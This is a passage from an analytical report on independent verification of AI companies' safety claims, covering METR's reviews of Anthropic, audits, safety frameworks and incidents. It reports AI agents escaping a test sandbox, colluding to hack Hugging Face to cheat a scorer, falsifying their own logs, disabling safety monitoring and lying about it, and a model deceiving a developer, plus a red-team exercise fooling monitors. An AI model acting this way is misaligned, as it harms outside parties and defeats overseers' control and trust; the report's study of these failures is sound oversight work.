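Anthropic had relied partly on the survey, but METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI could substantially speed up research, and contribute to the danger, well before it could do all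 of the research itself.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The tests are the better reason, since a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

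METR therefore judged that Anthropic's conclusion was correct but inadequately supported. That criticism was the useful part of the review, because the same survey methods might have produced the same reassurance about a dangerous model.

### Lighter reviews and closer ones

METR did not get steadily more access with each review. In September 2026, it published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, in which it could see the model's reasoning. The work was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This gave METR some protection, but less than an arrangement in which the company can only remove secrets.

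Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any of the review or stop its publication, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

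Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is sound but must assume its facts are correct. The section they reviewed depended on several facts that are hard to establish. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe unnoticed misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

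In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more evidence, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

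### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The internal data came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. If each model helps build the next one faster, outsiders have less time to examine each model, and a safety argument based on a model's limited abilities goes out of date sooner.

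Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data, which included training metrics, computing budgets, staffing figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

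Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR measured how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one. The answer was 1.9, so a year of recent work brought nearly as much improvement as two years had before. The calculation is sensitive to several choices:

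| Calculation | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure with all developers included might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or it might mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the later jump.

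METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It estimated, much more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. They also don't measure the overall acceleration, because a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a computer to run it, and may learn nothing from the result.

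How much of the acceleration to attribute to each input is still an open question. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour doubles and computing power doesn't change, progress is only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough illustration, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, and Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the whole gain.

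### What the redactions removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they could help competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

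Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa recounts that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. This is a serious reason, because an assessment prompted by worry about rapid progress would partly defeat its purpose if it taught competitors how to speed up. The same concern applies to nearly all the best evidence on the subject, so future assessments will probably have the same problem.

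Public information can't replace the missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine how METR reached that conclusion.

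Access still revealed a difference between the public and private reports that outsiders would not have seen. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

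The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to the factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

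METR's range is so wide that nobody can settle this by measuring more carefully. A threshold of exactly two is testable in principle, but the answer depends on which models and assumptions go into the calculation, and Anthropic makes the official judgement. It could reduce the problem by specifying the calculation in advance.

### Comparing several companies

A review of one company shows little about the rest of the industry. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each participating company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The evidence would include tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation from trends, observed real-world effects, and information requested from the companies.

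Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the company's permission or control. It found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. This finding concerns what could have happened, but it is more informative than separate assurances from the four companies because METR asked them about the same danger over the same period.

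METR also tested whether a company would notice a misbehaving AI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one and attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which they have for a model. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. That conclusion would be weaker if training taught models to stop writing down their plans.

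Developers can also test one another's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment and safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

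In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, each company used independent methods and had as much expertise as the developer. Competitors also have a motive to find faults, as the entrants to the AES competition did. But neither company saw the other's training records or internal deployments, and each had developed its tests mostly by studying its own models, so the tests may have missed faults specific to the other's models. Both companies also knew that they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which could have encouraged candour or politeness.

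### Government testers

Government institutes don't compete with developers, and some can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested models from both companies before release and published the results.

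Early access can also improve later tests. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same product's biological safeguards and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute versions with some protections removed and the written reasoning of the system that monitored for misuse. This access helped the testers find faults quickly, though an attacker would not have had it.

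Outside tests can also support a company's own warning. If a developer rated its model as able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and a government institute then found that the model could break into a well-secured test network, the finding would support the rating. But if the institute had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, the result would not show whether those safeguards would stop a customer from using the model for such attacks.

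### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these reviewers worked outside the company, with whatever it sent them. In autumn 2026, developers began to let evaluators work inside. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had desks and computers in its offices and could use its internal tools. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as employee-level access. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

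An embedded evaluator can notice things that nobody would think to request, such as a new way of using models or a warning that staff routinely ignore, and can ask for raw records after seeing a summary. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before Anthropic announced these terms and did not have this access. They expect later work to be done under different terms.

OpenAI made its own embedded arrangements that autumn with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The four have different specialities. Apollo, for example, has mostly studied deception and evaluation awareness, while Goodfire's methods might detect something that never appears in a model's answers. Anthropic's announcement covered only METR, so that arrangement depends more on one organisation's methods and judgement. But several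 reviewers who each see one part of a company may all miss a problem that spans those parts.

Critics complained that OpenAI's terms fell short of what it had pledged in September. The scope, length and publication terms of any embedded arrangement determine what outsiders gain from it. If the company chooses the topic, it can keep evaluators away from its weakest area. If the arrangement ends after a few weeks, evaluators can't check whether the company fixed the problems they found, or assess the next model. If the company can redact whatever it likes, evaluators may learn a great deal that they can't pass on. Anthropic's November redactions show that this can seriously limit even a review with generous access.

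EconoTimes reports a different criticism from Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face. She thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The impressions an evaluator forms inside a company are hard for others to reproduce, especially when the evidence is confidential. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them, and METR has acknowledged that working relationships create this pressure.

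Having to give an external reviewer complete records can lead a developer to check them and find problems before the review begins. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

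### Should reviewers check claims or produce evidence?

Verification means checking a claim that someone else has made. In September 2026, Cotra objected that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify and argued that outside reviewers should instead produce evidence about the risks.

METR's reviews contain plenty of support for the first part of this objection. In 2025 METR complained that Anthropic had not explained which tasks counted as "complex" when it claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on them. Anthropic could have dismissed nearly any example of successful hiding as too simple. Ratings such as "very low" and "low" have a similar weakness. If a reviewer thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 and the company thinks it is one in 100, both can call the risk low.

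A reviewer who sets out to produce evidence can ask a better question. In its November assessment, METR didn't need a claim from Anthropic to investigate how fast the company's models were improving and why, and it gave a numerical estimate with a range. The Frontier Risk Report likewise examined a danger that METR had chosen. People who distrust METR's opinion of the danger could still use such evidence to form their own, if they could see it.

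Brundage and colleagues argue for starting audits now. Few organisations can do this work, and the methods needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 will only develop if companies and auditors try them. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms. Waiting for developers to write precise claims could also take a long time, since an auditor's complaint is one of the few things likely to make them rewrite an untestable claim. In 2025, Anthropic dealt with many of METR's objections before publishing. Between drafts, significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine.

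Definite claims also help reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR's checklist required it to answer a specific question. METR could compare Anthropic's public figure, a factor of two, with the private estimate and report the discrepancy. It could not have done so if Anthropic had written only that AI was "helping" its researchers. This suggests that Cotra is right about many existing claims, but that the remedy is to demand more definite claims as well as independent evidence.

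A reviewer who produces evidence also needs stronger publication rights than one who only checks a claim. A reviewer checking a claim can publish a useful verdict of "supported" or "not supported" even if the underlying records stay secret, as financial auditors do. Evidence is of little use to readers who can't see it, and in November readers received METR's estimate without most of the evidence behind it. Cotra's approach would therefore work best if reviewers and developers agreed beforehand on a minimum set of measurements that the developer could not redact.

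## Published records and real incidents

Most people who have to judge an AI company's safety claims can't interview its staff or read its internal reports, so they rely on what developers and evaluators publish and on what becomes known when something goes wrong. Several research teams have read large numbers of the published documents.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Harvard's Belfer Center published the largest of these studies, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports on frontier AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in the reports, then narrowed them down.

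The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, and 179 of those met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety policies treat as credible.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific mitigation by the company that was proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and say explicitly what had prompted it. Only 25 findings had such a response, leaving 154 (86.0%) without one.

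The rule is strict and would exclude some real repairs. For example, OpenAI's update to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests would count only if OpenAI itself described the change and connected it to SecureBio's finding.

The 86% is the share of significant findings with no documented response, not the share that companies ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 findings, about 43% of the significant findings would remain unaddressed. Testers also report many problems privately before a model's release, and published reports may omit those that the developer fixes in time. But a documented response may not have worked, since a company can announce a new safeguard without anyone retesting it.

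Casper and colleagues establish that the public usually can't tell whether a company repaired a serious weakness that outsiders had found. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because red-teamers and government testers often defend their work by pointing to the repairs that follow. Companies could easily fill much of the gap by saying what they changed and why.

The researchers found even less evidence that governments responded. They found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

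### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and addressing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

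Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column below shows the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
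| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

(The paper's summary gives 51% for the last figure, because it uses 28% instead of 39% for risk analysis.)

Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against nuclear power, so the reasons companies lost points are more informative than the scores. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it impossible to show that a company broke its commitment.

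The ratings cover only what companies wrote, so a company with careful habits and a thin document would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. The ratings also measured whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was.

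The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Meta (21%) came just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) here. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, also considered companies' research and test reports, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third with 24%. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so sceptical readers can check the scoring. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

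### What test reports leave out

Developers usually publish a model report with each major release. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three of these reports against STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of the three authors independently coded most of the tests, and all three settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

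Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or said what result would have shown the company's conclusion to be wrong.

A test's format can change what a score means. OpenAI gave o3 a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between good models.

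Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. A reader of Google's chart would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on these questions. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison favours the model.)

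Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed. McCaslin was STREAM's lead author, so the comparison does not independently test whether the checklist covers the right things.

Many models have no published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so it probably exaggerates how many important models lack results.

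Academic research on alignment may have a similar weakness. Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie was the only coder, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so about a quarter of alignment papers could still cite such a check. Because nobody has had time to replicate a new paper, the count mostly measures whether authors arranged a check before publishing. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

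### An update that flattered its users

Incidents show how a system behaved in situations that nobody had designed as tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

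On 2 May, OpenAI published an explanation of why its checks had not stopped the release. The results of its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that determined whether a model could be released measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval than to the testers' impressions.

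The tests may have been accurate about what they measured, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about something else. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like a model will reward sycophancy, the fault OpenAI needed to find. The update also added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

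Better testing would very probably have caught the sycophancy. Researchers had been measuring it for years, and the company's published rules for its models already prohibited them from flattering users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores were good.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious failure, which began during the company's own tests in July 2026. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

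The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some were impossible. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

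The incident disproves the safeguard claim that the test environment kept agents apart and offline. That claim had been false since May. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

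Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

A test before release would not have helped, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Monitoring during training might have helped. When OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sent one another unauthorised messages. But it used a monitor it had improved after learning what to look for, so the warning was less obvious at the time than it looks now. One of the outside investigators later wrote a post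 called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Simpler precautions would also have been worthwhile, such as removing tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable or giving agents an acceptable way to give up. Tests of single agents would probably have missed much of the danger, because these agents did things together that none could have done alone. For the same reason, an agent's failure on its own ExploitGym task did not reliably indicate what a group could do to a real company.

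The attack also supports the warning in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

### What the outside investigation could establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

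The agents researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Auditors therefore can't assume that a transcript is accurate if the agent could tamper with it.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and gaps in the data. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed this access because they had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

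OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

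In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader called these terms "extremely restrictive" and objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

The criticism of the investigation's scope is fair. The investigators could establish what the agents did and much of their reasoning, but not how training had produced such agents. Outsiders need to know that to judge whether OpenAI's fixes will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts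 that this could take weeks or months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, which makes the question pressing.

### Other agents that exceeded their instructions

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

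Whether a test would have prevented the Medicare breach depends on what the agent had been told to do and which safeguards were running. Because of the delay, the public record contained no trace of the breach in July or August, so a lack of known incidents in those months was weak evidence that agents were staying within their limits.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases undermine any safety argument that relies on a monitor the agent can change. A test could plausibly have revealed the problem, since Anthropic had already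 used a similar one in its saboteur experiment, when it asked models to repair a safety monitor.

Safety tests can themselves cause harm. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people during safety testing. Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project, and then lied that it had been an innocent mistake. The test measured hacking ability, so it called for some hostile behaviour. But Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that it should basically never lie or deceive, and here it did both. The testing caught the behaviour, though only after the model had involved a developer outside the test.

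### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

One incident can disprove a claim that agents are unable to leave their test environment. To estimate how often agents misbehave from a count of incidents, someone also needs to know how much people used the agents and what share of the failures became known.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's agents had carried out a billion tasks and the company had published every failure. Nineteen cases would then mean 19 failures per billion tasks. If the agents had instead carried out 10 million tasks and only one failure in ten had come to light, the same 19 cases would mean 190 failures, or 19 per million tasks, which is a thousand times the first rate.

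Incident counts also rise when people look harder. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, which could mean that its agents behaved worse then, or that the company searched those months more closely after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic noticed its fourth break-in only because staff were assembling records for METR. A ranking of companies by published incidents would favour whichever one searched least. It would also depend on the definition of an incident, since the attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one case or 700.

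Aviation can calculate accident rates because airlines record their flights and crashes are hard to hide. Anthropic came closer to calculating such a rate than most AI companies when it searched about 481 million transcripts. The four known break-ins would be about one per 120 million transcripts, but the true rate is higher if the search missed any. The rate during cybersecurity tests could be higher still if most of the transcripts came from ordinary work that gave the model no reason to attack anything.

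## How organisations weaken verification

A company's own staff search for incidents, write up test results and answer reviewers' questions, all under pressure from deadlines and managers. Outside reviewers are also under pressure if they want the company to invite them back. The best evidence that such pressure changes what reviewers report comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent measurements.

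### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered yearly audits of the factories most likely to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The court had foreseen some of the risks, so audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

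These rules did not work. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) infers that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, starting in 2009. About half stayed in the old system. The other half, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

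- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

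A 20% chance of a repeat measurement, called a back-check, is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The colleges also visited a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect their work to be checked. In that sample, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. In a later summary of the work, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues give the figures for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% actually did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, perhaps because a suspiciously clean report would have attracted attention.

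The new system made auditors 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. Plants also cut their pollution, by 28% according to the summary. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The state adopted the reform in January 2015.

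Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its auditor on top of paying the higher fee.

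Conditions in Gujarat also differ from those in AI. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and almost 10% of plants had their electricity cut off at some point in the year before the experiment. A second engineer can check a reading by sampling the same chimney with the same equipment, while two AI evaluators may disagree about what to measure. The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt audits, even with licensing rules in place, but these differences make it weaker evidence that the same reform would work for AI developers. The laboratories that certify software under the Common Criteria also depend on fees from the companies they assess.

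### Challenger and the 737 MAX

An organisation can also weaken its checks without anyone lying. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design called for no damage at all. They studied the damage and concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers repeated the process, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept what they once considered a sign of trouble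 because nothing terrible has happened yet.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he felt he had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally the engineers had to prove it was safe. The evidence against a cold launch looked weaker than it was because the discussion covered only flights with damage, which included both warm and cold ones. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings at these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches with usable records.

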